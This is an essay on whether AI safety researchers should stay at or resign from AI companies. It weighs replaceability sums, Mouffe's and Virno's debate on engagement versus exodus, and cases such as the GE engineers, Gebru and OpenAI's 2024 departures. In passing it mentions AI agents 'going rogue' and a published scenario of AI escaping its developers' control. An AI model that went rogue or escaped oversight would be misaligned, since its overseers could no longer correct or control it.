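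To justify leaving, the researcher would have to do 3.62 worth of good elsewhere, the gap between 2 if she stays and −1.62 if her replacement takes over. A capable person may well manage that. People who use the argument in conversation usually leave out this alternative work and compare only the researcher with her replacement, which makes staying look overwhelmingly better. Alternative work was Glover's first side effect. George has no good alternative, so his case is a poor guide for an AI researcher with several offers.

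The sum also shows that being replaceable is a reason to stay only if the replacement would do more harm than good. If the replacement would do 4 units of good instead of 1, leaving is worth 4.08 even if outside work is worth 3, and the case for leaving gets stronger as the company becomes more likely to find such a person.

The replacement may also leave useful work elsewhere. If the company hires him from a non-profit where his work was worth 2 units, the non-profit's expected loss is 1.8 with r at 0.9. The researcher with the better outside option would then achieve 0.58 by leaving, and should stay after all. These values are hard to know in advance, and few people who resign ever find out who replaced them.

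### Do departures make a company less careful?

In a 2026 thread headed *idea* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a former OpenAI employee proposed a pledge for company safety staff. They would pledge not to directly improve the technique of training models on people's ratings, or to write the documents that describe how a model should behave. Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic writing such documents. One reader replied that safety staff help the companies build more capable models anyway, so it would be "better to just quit".

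Another participant thought this was a bad trade-off. In their view, people influence the culture where they work, so when one worried person leaves, the company becomes less aware of risk and almost nothing else changes. The average replacement would be slightly less competent and much less worried. The participant argued that if many people had followed the advice earlier, AI agents would have started going rogue about a year later than they did, but in companies whose remaining staff did not care. Those companies would have disclosed less, covered up more, and not pushed for regulation or a pause.

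This resembles Hirschman's example of a school that loses its most demanding parents. The effect could be large even if the staff stays the same size. Imagine a company of 1,000 people, 100 of whom worry seriously about catastrophe. Fifty of those 100 leave, and the company replaces them from a pool in which one applicant in ten is worried. It then has 55 worried employees, 45% fewer than before, with no loss of working capacity. If the departures also persuade worried applicants to stay away, it has 50.

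The critic answered that this was the wrong comparison. A person can spend the same effort fighting a company from outside, by speaking or organising against it, and which works better depends on how "far gone" the company is. The critic's example was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI, and the critic guessed that he had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying. This puts o back into the sum. Neither participant offered measurements of how companies change after people leave.

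At a company with a strong reputation for safety, the replacement may be as worried about the technology's risks as the employee who left. The argument for staying is stronger at companies where worried applicants are rare, which fits Buck Shlegeris's advice not to leave companies with very few safety staff.

They also disagreed about what counts as safety work. The participant who favoured staying said that contributions to safety are harder to see than contributions to progress, so people give up a lot of safety to avoid a little acceleration. The critic replied that training on people's ratings was presented as safety work, was easy to see, and greatly sped up the race. The first participant accepted the example but argued that future methods of controlling AI will also make it more useful, so anyone who refuses to work on them will have no effect on safety either.

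The critic agreed that the two kinds of work come together, and so wanted both slowed down. Because they come together, s and h are not separate quantities in the sum. If the researcher's 5 units of good come from a method that also makes the product sell, her harm may be 4 rather than 3. Staying is then worth 1, and she should leave even for the less valuable outside job. The pledge's author had tried to avoid this problem by studying how training on ratings goes wrong, without trying to make it work better.

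### When many leave together

A company can usually replace one researcher, but it may struggle to replace fifty in the same month. If outside work is worth 3 in the first invented case, and a joint departure cuts the chance of replacing each person from 0.9 to 0.4, then leaving together is worth 0.4 × (−1.8) + 3 = 2.28 per person, compared with 2 for staying. Each researcher who considers only their own departure decides to stay, though all of them would do more good by leaving together. Researchers can try to solve this problem by promising to stop work once enough others have signed the same promise.

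Leaving together can also make things worse. If the only people willing to replace the fifty do no good and 3 units of harm, leaving is worth 1.8, and staying is again the better choice. The participant who defended staying feared a similar effect, guessing that shaming AI researchers would slow the technology by 1% and reduce awareness of risk in the field by 10%. Holden Karnofsky claims that AI would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries avoided the companies, but this is also a judgment about how easily the companies would replace them. Even if he is right about the speed, his claim doesn't address what those people could do elsewhere.

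The critic cited as a precedent society's success in discouraging nuclear power and encouraging renewable energy. But that campaign, as the critic described it, worked through regulation and public opinion, so we can learn little from it about what happens when only the engineers who worry about accidents resign.

Some acts start what Glover calls a spiral. They change how other people behave, which changes how still others behave, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A resignation could start a spiral if it made the next one easier. Glover warned that we can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so a researcher who resigns in the hope of starting one is taking a gamble. Another researcher might be tempted to keep her salary while fifty colleagues resign, on the grounds that fifty are enough. Glover thought that standing aside is unfair only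 if it makes the others' task harder. The Pomona College notes object that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it makes nobody else work harder.

### Working for an organisation that does net harm

Carlsmith faced the objection that Anthropic does more harm than good and that nobody should work for such an organisation. He disagreed that Anthropic does more harm than good, though with less confidence than he would have liked. He also said the question was "not a decisive crux", as long as his own work there would do good.

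Carlsmith granted that someone who joins an organisation should by default expect to strengthen whatever it already does, so joining a harmful one will usually do harm. A particular person's work can still have a better effect than the organisation as a whole, and Carlsmith believed this of several people he knew, some of them at organisations he considered more harmful than Anthropic. He admitted that one has to look at each case and allow for bias. His evidence was a fairly strong intuition about people he knew, which will not persuade anyone who suspects that all employees feel the same way about their friends.

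Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that this was the most likely reason he would ever leave. So it is not quite fair to object, as one reader did, that he overlooked the obvious option of working against the organisation, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. But he chose not to explain how he compared his job with the alternatives, so readers can check every part of his case except the comparison that decides its conclusion.

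The same gap can appear in judgments about whole companies. Carlsmith felt worse about the AI industry when he pictured it without Anthropic. In a footnote, he added that one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that the company's concentration of safety researchers could make the picture misleading. It is very hard to guess whether the world would be better or worse if those people were spread across governments, universities and rival companies.

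AI companies also apply the older chemist's argument to themselves. Carlsmith thinks that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not justify the present risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else would build it anyway. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. He argues that some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic would not get them to stop by acting as it wants every company to act. He thinks a time might come when Anthropic should drop out even if they continue.

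### What no sum can settle

Better estimates would improve the calculation, but even perfect ones would not answer every objection. Suppose a reluctant man is offered a job supervising a camp's gas chamber. He would do 50 units of harm there, the keen rival who would certainly replace him would do 60, and he could do 3 units of good elsewhere. Accepting comes to −50 and refusing to −57, so by this method he should accept. Most people think that he must refuse, or at least that he does something terrible if he accepts. Anyone who agrees believes that some jobs are off limits whatever the rival is like, and then has to decide whether building dangerous AI is one of them, which the inequality cannot settle.

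The calculation also leaves out Williams's point that it matters who does the harm, because it adds the researcher's harm and her replacement's harm in the same units. And a favourable total does not give a company the right to endanger people or show that any of them agreed to the risk.

A researcher who refuses the job on these grounds may be right, but she should recognise that other people will be harmed if her replacement is worse. If the work is wrong, a researcher who accepts because the overall outcome is better with her in the job has still, on Lepora and Goodin's view, contributed to that wrong. She should say so when people ask what she does.

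## Why do agonistic theorists reject withdrawal from institutions, and are they right?

A researcher can know how much blame she would bear for staying without knowing whether leaving would change anything. Political theorists have argued about the same question on a larger scale, where people consider leaving the state or capitalism as a whole. Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian theorist, is one of the best-known critics of leaving. She defends agonism, the view that democratic politics is lasting conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to compete. She thinks people who want to change an unjust order have to engage with its institutions.

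Mouffe writes about radical left-wing politics, and her examples are parties, trade unions and protest movements. She does not apply her argument to researchers' careers, so doing so is an inference. It is worth trying because she objects to withdrawal itself, so her objection would hold even for a researcher with an excellent offer elsewhere.

### Virno, Hardt and Negri on leaving

Mouffe's main opponents are the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno and the co-authors Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri. They drew on workerism, an Italian Marxist movement of the 1960s whose members believed that workers' resistance drives the development of capitalism.

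Virno was active in the radical groups of the 1970s. Neundlinger and Raunig (2025) report in *Exodus. Paolo Virno and the Political Philosophy of Flight* that he spent three years in prison before his acquittal. His first essay on exodus, published in 1981, took up Marx's image of workers in America who could leave the factories and live without a boss because land was cheap and seemed inexhaustible. Their departure disrupted a system that needed their labour. Virno concluded that people who desert a conflict change its conditions, which they would have accepted by staying to fight. He added that people fight better when they have something to lose, such as a new way of life they have already begun.

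He later used the biblical story to make the same point. The Israelites seemed to have a choice between obeying Pharaoh and rebelling against him, but they left, which nobody had anticipated.

In a 1994 essay, available in English as Generation Online's *Action, Work, Intellect*, Virno argued that modern workers had a particular reason to leave. Factory work used to be silent and repetitive, and people went into politics to speak in front of others and deal with the unexpected. Employers now pay them to do both, and they communicate, improvise and cooperate at work much as performers do. Virno used Marx's term "general intellect" for the shared abilities this work requires, such as language, learning and abstraction. Companies depend on these abilities but keep them inside a hierarchy. He thought people could recover them for politics only by developing them outside paid work and in opposition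 to it.

Virno's description fits AI researchers well, though he did not write about them. A safety researcher may spend her days discussing with colleagues what a powerful technology could do to everyone, while her managers decide which of those discussions have any effect.

Virno defined exodus as mass defection from the state and a movement towards a public sphere that the state does not run, not as "exiting on tiptoe through the back door". He called it a "founding leave-taking" because he thought that getting away and founding something each depended on the other. In the democracy he hoped for, minorities would act together through leagues and councils without trying to become a majority or a government.

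Hardt and Negri extended the idea to the whole world in *Empire* (2000) and *Multitude* (2004). They argue that power now belongs to Empire, a network of national and international bodies with no centre and no outside. Workers in the factory age resisted by sabotage, but Hardt and Negri think people should now desert the places of power. *Refiguring the multitude*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, quotes their claim that democracy today takes the form of "a flight, an exodus from sovereignty".

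Hardt and Negri call the people whose cooperation keeps Empire going the "multitude", and expect them to use that cooperation to govern themselves. Virno was less hopeful. He thought people had become more active at work, but partly by helping to make their own jobs insecure.

### Mouffe's argument for engagement

In *Critique as Counter-Hegemonic Intervention*, Mouffe (2008) contrasts withdrawing from institutions and engaging with them. She returned to the contrast in her book *Agonistics* (2013) and discussed the book with Oppelt (2014) in *Thinking the World Politically*. The dispute over the eight-week test can illustrate each step of her abstract argument.

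She begins with antagonism, her term for the idea that some conflicts have no rational solution. The researcher and her managers might agree on every fact about the new model and still disagree about whether its benefits justify the danger to people who never accepted it. More discussion might not bring them closer.

Mouffe infers that no social order is neutral. Every order temporarily settles such conflicts in somebody's favour and excludes other possibilities. It is hegemonic when people take the settlement for common sense and forget that it could have been different. For example, everyone at the company may assume that the launch date comes first and that testers use whatever time remains. Managers chose this arrangement, though it looks like a fact about the business, and they could have based the date on the test results instead.

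If people made the arrangement, they can remake it. Mouffe thinks her opponents miss this because they still hold an old Marxist view of the state as a single apparatus of domination that nobody can transform and that has to wither away.

Mouffe argues that critics must take the present arrangement apart, which she calls disarticulation, and then combine old and new elements in a different way, which she calls re-articulation. The researcher does the first when she shows her colleagues that the launch date is a choice. She does the second if she gets the company to adopt a rule that test results decide the date, and finds engineers who will work by it. Mouffe insists on re-articulation because other people can also exploit a crisis, and she notes that the right has often built the order that followed one. If a scandal discredits the company's testing and the critics have no rule to propose,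 the communications department may write the new rule instead.

Mouffe wants groups with different demands to form a "chain of equivalence" and oppose a common adversary without becoming alike. Safety researchers who fear a catastrophe and illustrators who object to companies training models on their drawings want different things, but they could campaign together against a company's power to decide alone. Mouffe thinks the adversary has to be more specific than "Empire" or "Capitalism", so that people know which centres of power to target. She calls the long struggle that follows a "war of position", a phrase she takes from the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci. Movements, parties and unions fight it in many institutions at once.

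Mouffe's demand that critics build something is persuasive, and it also counts against some people who stay. She told Oppelt that two other agonistic theorists, Bonnie Honig and William Connolly, celebrate a politics of disturbance and neglect the work of creating new institutions. An insider who objects to a rule at every meeting but never proposes a replacement has the same fault.

The claim that people can change institutions does not by itself show that a critic should engage with a particular one. Every social order could be different, but a given company may not change before it releases a model. Mouffe does not estimate how likely change is or how long it would take, and a researcher choosing between jobs needs some idea of both.

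Some of Mouffe's criticism also concerns beliefs that few researchers hold. She rejects the idea that the multitude has a natural unity and could one day rule itself without law or a state. Someone who leaves an AI company to found a testing laboratory does not believe this, and may well want more laws.

Mouffe is also not entirely fair to Virno when she describes exodus as mere withdrawal. Neundlinger and Raunig describe it as an escape that always implies a founding. In the 2009 essay collection *Art and Contemporary Critical Practice*, Raunig and Ray likewise deny that exodus is a naive exit from every kind of institution, and write of "institutions of exodus". Mouffe herself mentions the leagues and councils that Virno wants to build. Her better objection is that the people who found them refuse to seek a majority or to govern, which leaves others to make the laws. An institute can write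 an excellent standard for testing AI models, but companies can ignore it unless a legislature or their customers make them adopt it.

Mouffe says in her interview with Ouziel, *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, that she would defend her conception of politics by showing that it helps people understand more than its rivals do. She does not claim that it is the one true conception. Her example is the break-up of Yugoslavia, which she says liberal theorists could not make sense of. By that standard, her view of withdrawal should also help explain what happens to critics who engage with institutions and to critics who leave them.

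### How institutions absorb their critics

Critics who engage with an institution risk co-optation, in which the institution absorbs them or their demands and so removes the threat they posed. Mouffe, in *Democratic Politics in the Age of Post-Fordism*, takes her main example from *The New Spirit of Capitalism* by Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello. The counterculture of the 1960s attacked hierarchy and demanded autonomy, authenticity and self-management. As employers moved from the disciplined factory to looser networks of workers, they adopted these demands and turned them into new forms of control. For instance, someone who manages her own projects may work later into the evening than a foreman would have asked her to.

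Gramsci used the terms "passive revolution" and "hegemony through neutralization" for cases where the people in charge satisfy a demand in a way that stops it from threatening them.

Suppose safety researchers demand that a panel approve the tests before every release, and that management be unable to overrule it. They want better tests, and they also want to take a decision away from managers. The company responds by doubling the testing budget and publishing a long report with each model. The public may be safer as a result, but managers still choose the release date, the reports help sell the models, and the researchers find it harder to rally their colleagues because the company seems to have listened. In an honest compromise, managers would have given up some of their power over the date. Critics of company ethics programmes often suspect that these programmes work the same way as the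 reports.

This seems to undermine Mouffe's case, because critics who engage with an institution give it the ideas and people it needs to neutralise its critics. Some workerists drew that conclusion. Marijanovic (2024) recounts in *The Politics of Withdrawal* that Mario Tronti argued that workers who collaborated with the capitalist state had only helped to stabilise capitalism. Yet Tronti never left the Italian Communist Party, which he criticised harshly for such collaboration.

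Leaving would not have protected the counterculture, however. Many of its members had rejected conventional careers, and employers used their ideas anyway. Similarly, a researcher who resigns and publishes a new method for testing models cannot control what companies do with it. Mouffe thinks the theorists of exodus underestimate this danger because they see capital as merely reacting to workers rather than taking the initiative.

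But Mouffe offers no way to tell, while it is happening, whether critics are changing an institution or being absorbed by it. Managers may hold meetings, adopt their critics' vocabulary and hire a few of them whether they intend to change or to neutralise the critics. Because Mouffe regards every order as precarious, a critic whose engagement has changed nothing so far can always believe that it still might. Thomson's officials, who kept saving their influence for the next decision, could have reasoned the same way.

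People outside the company are better placed to say that it has not met a demand. Its own researchers may need its approval before they contradict it, but an independent critic can immediately say that the researchers asked for power over the release date and did not get it. A movement that engages with companies therefore has good reason to keep some members outside them. Mouffe could accept this, since her war of position takes place in many institutions.

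### Departures that continue the argument

Jennet Kirkpatrick, in *The Virtues of Exit* (2017), distinguishes kinds of departure that Mouffe tends to treat together. As Marijanovic explains, Kirkpatrick notes that people may leave noisily or quietly, and alone or with others. She calls an exit "attached" if those who leave still try to change the leaders, policies or political ideas of the place they left.

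Her strongest example is the flight of enslaved people from the American South. Frederick Douglass, Harriet Jacobs and William Wells Brown escaped to the North and joined the campaign to abolish slavery. They had to escape before they could speak as people who had lived under it. Kirkpatrick also discusses Americans who avoided the Vietnam draft by moving to Canada or Europe, where they campaigned against the war.

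She does not count every escape as political. Someone who fled slavery only to be safe and free made what she calls a "garden-variety" exit, however right and brave it was.

An employee at an AI company is in a far better position than an enslaved person, and she can usually say something from inside. But the examples show that people sometimes have to leave before they can take part in politics. This is hard to fit into Mouffe's contrast between withdrawal and engagement. A researcher whose employer approves her public statements may likewise be able to speak more freely if she resigns, though a confidentiality agreement can still prevent her from describing what she saw.

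Henry David Thoreau is a harder case. He lived in a cabin at Walden Pond from 1845 to 1847, and in 1846 he was jailed for refusing to pay his poll tax in protest at slavery and the war against Mexico. Losing six years of one man's taxes had little effect on Massachusetts. The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought he had acted out of concern for his own integrity, since he did not act with others. Kirkpatrick replies that he stayed connected to politics through his writing and agitation. His refusal mattered mainly because he published his reasons for it in an essay on civil disobedience that became highly influential.

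Honig, whom Mouffe accuses of neglecting construction, also objects to withdrawal. She thinks people may need to leave for a time to practise other ways of living. But in her view, their refusal becomes political only when they return to change the "city", her word for the political community they left. If they stay away, the old order remains in charge. Her argument is close to Mouffe's, but she treats leaving as a possible first stage of engagement.

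Marijanovic thinks that all three theorists define politics too narrowly. He argues that people can act politically by turning away from an institution, and his main example against Mouffe and Honig is the workerists' refusal of work. Capitalists need labour, so workers can attack them by withholding it. One workerist valued the unofficial strikes at the car maker FIAT in 1963 partly because the strikers refused to follow the established rules of industrial relations. The strikers were in conflict with their employer even though they were not negotiating with it.

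Marijanovic supports this with Arendt's view that governments have power only while people actively support them. Étienne de la Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, had reached a similar conclusion. He told the subjects of a tyrant that they did not have to topple him, only to "support him no longer".

This is a good reply to the claim that withdrawal cannot be a form of conflict. But la Boétie's tyrant falls when the whole country stops obeying, and the factory closes when most of the workers walk out. One safety researcher's resignation has little effect on her company's operations, just as Thoreau's refusal to pay his tax had little effect on Massachusetts. Mouffe's second move also applies to strikers, because somebody has to decide how the factory will run when it reopens.

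Marijanovic's account of Serbia illustrates the danger she has in mind. The main opposition parties had repeatedly failed to defeat the ruling party, and accused it of rigging elections. They boycotted the 2020 parliamentary election to deny it legitimacy. The ruling party won overwhelmingly and then faced less scrutiny in parliament. Marijanovic still considers the boycott more democratic than voting in some ways. He may be right, and the opposition might have lost anyway, but its absence made it easier for the government to do what it wanted.

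The political theorist Glen Coulthard's work on Indigenous politics in Canada also gives Mouffe some support. He urges Indigenous peoples to turn away from the state and rebuild their own practices on their own lands, but he also credits protests and blockades for the negotiations over Indigenous rights in the previous forty years. During the Idle No More protests of 2012 and 2013, the prime minister called a meeting with the Assembly of First Nations. So even a leading advocate of turning away seems to think that people sometimes have to confront the state to get anything from it.

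### What Mouffe means by an institution

A researcher can't follow Mouffe's advice to engage with institutions without knowing what Mouffe means by the word. Wallaschek (2017), in *Chantal Mouffe und die Institutionenfrage*, argues that Mouffe never develops a specific concept of an institution. She uses the word for the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, and also for the separation of church and state. These two kinds of institution have little in common, and changing them would require different methods.

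This is a serious gap because her theory relies on institutions to turn antagonism, in which enemies may want to destroy each other, into agonism, in which adversaries compete peacefully. Wallaschek says she leaves it unclear how institutions do this and underestimates the conflict inside them. He suggests borrowing from followers of the Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas, who study the state as a changing balance of forces.

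If we look at a company in the same way, it no longer seems to have one opinion. The safety team may have an ally in the legal department, and engineers may dislike the launch date as much as the testers do. This supports staying, since an insider can find allies that outsiders may not know about. But senior managers can end an internal conflict by closing a team or moving its members, so power inside a company is often very uneven.

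Wallaschek also shows that Mouffe wants to combine work in parliament with movements outside it. Her "engagement" is therefore much broader than working in, for or with the institution one hopes to change. A campaigner who lobbies for a law on testing is engaged in Mouffe's sense, whether they left an AI company or never worked for one. Mouffe's support for engagement therefore doesn't show that researchers should keep their jobs.

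### Three researchers

In a hypothetical case, three colleagues all opposed the eight-week test. Anna resigns, takes a job in another field and never mentions the matter again. Bea resigns and founds an institute that tests AI models and publishes the results. Clara stays and tries to change how the company decides on releases.

Mouffe's argument applies most clearly to Anna. Her departure did not change the release practice, and other people will decide what replaces it, if anything does. Virno would not defend her either, because she left quietly and founded nothing. In Kirkpatrick's terms, hers is a garden-variety exit. She may still have been right to go, because she was exhausted or did not want to be complicit, but she was not trying to change the company by leaving.

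Anna might not stay silent. Joseph Rotblat would at first have looked much like her, years before he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences. A judgment about someone's exit can therefore change long after they leave.

Mouffe's argument applies much less clearly to Bea, who has withdrawn from her employer but is still engaged in the dispute. When Bea publishes results that the company missed, she undermines the assumption that companies can test their own models adequately. When she offers a working alternative, she makes the second move as well. Mouffe told Oppelt that challenging what exists is not enough, and that creating new institutions matters too.

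Mouffe's criticism would apply to Bea if she thought that publishing was enough. Mouffe rejects the idea that a better order will appear once critics have exposed the faults of the present one. Somebody has to persuade a legislature or a group of customers to use Bea's results, and if she regards this as beneath a scientist, the companies' lobbyists will meet less opposition. Her departure also leaves Clara with one fewer ally inside the company, as Hirschman would have predicted.

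Founding an institute does not free Bea from institutional pressures either. Raunig and Ray's book came out of a three-year project partly funded by the European Union, and they discuss the contradiction in being a "project institution". An institution is supposed to last, but a project ends, and the people who work on it have little security. Bea may spend her third year looking for money to fund a fourth.

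Clara's position fits Mouffe's theory less well than it first appears, though she seems to be the one who follows Mouffe's advice. In the interview with Ouziel, Mouffe describes adversaries as opponents who recognise each other's right to defend their views and follow procedures that both accept. An opposition politician who loses a vote keeps her seat and can attack the government again the next day. If Clara loses an argument, her managers can move her to another team or dismiss her. They also write the procedures under which she objects. They may treat her with great respect, but she depends on their goodwill, unlike an adversary in Mouffe's sense.

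Mouffe also holds that people can settle moral questions as individuals, but in politics they always act as part of an "us". Clara is taking a moral stand while she writes memos alone, and she begins to act politically when her colleagues join her.

Mouffe is hardly to blame for this poor fit, since she is describing democratic politics, not the workplace. But her theory suggests what Clara lacks. Clara would be closer to an adversary if she belonged to a union that management had to bargain with, if a law protected employees who report dangers, or if the safety team had to approve every model before release. Clara and her colleagues might win the union or the approval power themselves. They would need a legislature to pass the law, and Bea is freer than they are to tell legislators why it is necessary.

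## What do researchers achieve by leaving?

Anna and Bea both left the company with the eight-week test, but only Bea gave its critics anything they could use. A researcher who leaves withdraws her labour, which harms the company only if it cannot easily replace her. She may also release information that the company kept private, if she saw something worth revealing and is free to reveal it. She may lend credibility to a warning that people had ignored. Or she may take her skills, and sometimes her colleagues, to an institute like Bea's or a rival company. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, he withdrew his labour but did none of the other things.

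Resigning makes a warning more credible because the employee gives up a job to make it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees truly fear a catastrophe. In a given year, 10% of those 300 resign with a public warning, and so do 1% of the other 700, perhaps because they want attention or have quarrelled with a manager. That makes 30 sincere warnings and 7 insincere ones, so someone who resigns with a warning has an 81% chance of truly fearing a catastrophe, compared with 30% for a random employee. The resignation is good evidence that the person believes the warning, but much weaker evidence that the warning is correct.

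### How often officials resign in protest

The best-known count of public resignations concerns American government. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied people who had served between 1900 and 1970 as assistant secretaries or higher, or in senior White House posts. They left out those who had probably gone because of age or illness. A review in the Foreign Service Journal (1975) gives their main results, including a comparison with Britain:

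| How they left | Number | Later held an equal or higher post |
|---|---|---|
| United States, quietly | 355 | 73 (20.6%) |
| United States, in public protest | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| Britain, quietly | 36 | 15 (41.7%) |
| Britain, in public protest | 42 | 19 (45.2%) |

Fewer than one in eleven of the Americans protested. If the protesters had returned to high office as often as those who left quietly, about seven would have come back instead of one. In Britain, protest made almost no difference to a minister's chances of returning. A British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament and can continue the argument there, while an American official usually returns to private life.

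The figures do not prove that protest ruined the Americans' careers. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, pointed out that a protester might not return because another party had taken power or because he was too disillusioned to want to. The book also counted as protesters all those who made "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" criticisms between six months before resigning and two years after, whatever their motive. Shapiro thought that some of them were vain or wanted to be president.

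Weisband and Franck believed that senior officials who opposed the Vietnam War would have rallied the opposition if they had resigned and said why. George Ball, whose colleagues had made him their devil's advocate, told Weisband and Franck that Vietnam took up perhaps 5% of his time and was not his responsibility. The reviewer of their book in the *Foreign Service Journal* doubted that resignations would have helped much, because the war's opponents did not lack information. He thought that even the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, had changed few minds.

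No comparable count exists for AI companies. Their researchers have no seat in Parliament to fall back on, but rival companies compete to hire them, so a public protest may hurt their careers less than it hurt those of American officials.

### The General Electric engineers

On 2 February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in California. They said they had come to believe nuclear power was too dangerous. Bridenbaugh had been managing a review of the Mark I, a type of reactor containment, and thought some plants should shut down until engineers knew whether the containment could withstand a serious accident.

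The three testified before Congress later that month and campaigned for Proposition 15, a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power in California. They also founded a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one in June. Shortly before the vote, the state legislature had passed milder laws, including one that blocks new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste. The engineers may have helped get these laws passed, but the legislators wanted to offer voters an alternative to the ballot measure, and the campaign for that measure had started before the engineers resigned.

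Their work as consultants is easier to trace. Because the three had left together and set up a firm, they could go on using their knowledge after the newspapers lost interest. The firm advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, which opened twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The failure of reactors with Mark I containments at Fukushima in 2011 only partly vindicates Bridenbaugh, because that accident began with a tsunami and a long loss of power, which was not the case he had been studying.

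### An exit that created a competitor

Anthropic's founders, who started the company in 2021, had also left an employer together, but they went on to build the same technology. They broke away from OpenAI and promised to put more emphasis on safety, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

Few people who leave an employer gain as much power over a technology as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the critic Nathan Calvin, who had asked what kind of company it really was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out both men's evidence. Amodei listed costly decisions such as supporting California's SB 53, delaying a model called Mythos, filtering out dangerous biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based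 in China. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to Advertising.gr's *Anthropic*, this was the largest such sale in history. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because of its approach to safety, and they built one of its strongest rivals. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have faced less pressure to hurry, but nobody could have pointed to a large competitor that behaved more carefully. Whether the founders did more good than harm depends on which effect is greater, and accurately listing the benefits and harms doesn't settle that.

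Their departure may also have made OpenAI less careful, as Hirschman's model would predict. Others there still led safety work after 2021, but several of them left in 2024.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. In December she set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

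More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It also said it would change how it handled sensitive departures and how it reviewed research. The paper came out the following month, and its description of language models as "stochastic parrots" became famous. Google's attempt to keep its name off the paper probably gave the paper far more readers.

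In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations. The institute lets researchers study the harms of AI without asking a technology company for permission. Its staff don't have access to Google's unpublished systems, so they work from public information or what affected people tell them. The dispute over whether Gebru had resigned or been dismissed affected how her colleagues reacted, because those who might have ignored a resignation saw a dismissal as a threat to their own research.

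### OpenAI in 2024

Some well-known researchers have issued warnings when they left AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google. He was famous enough that people would have listened wherever he worked.

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Sutskever publicly said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, then founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. OpenAI dissolved their team. This left OpenAI without most of its internal advocates for the team's research, and Sutskever's company added a competitor to the industry.

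Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Departing employees had to sign a secret agreement not to criticise OpenAI. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth.

The news site Vox revealed these terms in May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements and told them they would keep their shares. The company made these changes within days of the report, which probably prompted them.

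Dropping the agreements was easy for OpenAI because it did not delay any models. Everyone could also see who was responsible, as in the quickest successes that Pi and colleagues found. Journalists had documents to show, so the information had more effect than general warnings usually do.

In June thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six did not give their names. They asked companies to

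- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let current and former employees criticise them openly, while protecting trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed.

OpenAI had already largely granted the first request. The others required companies to give up some control, and progress on them was slower, though California later gave some AI workers legal protection when they report dangers.

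Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and lose control of the resulting AI. US Vice President J. D. Vance said in an interview that he had read it, though this doesn't prove that it changed American policy. A forecaster needs public trust more than access to a particular company's files, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had given people a reason to trust him.

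### Two warnings in one week

In February 2026 two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted a letter saying that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioterrorism and other connected crises. He was proud of his work there but had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and he planned to study poetry.

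When Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI, she explained why in an essay in the *New York Times*. She had joined to help the company foresee the problems it would cause, and had slowly concluded that it had stopped asking what those problems might be. OpenAI had just begun to put advertisements in its chatbot, ChatGPT. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and Hitzig feared that the company would use this information to manipulate them. She also feared that the advertising money would tempt the company to break its own rules.

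OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders can check whether it kept that promise, so Hitzig's warning gives them something to watch for. Sharma's letter names no decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so a manager who agreed with all of it would not know what to change.

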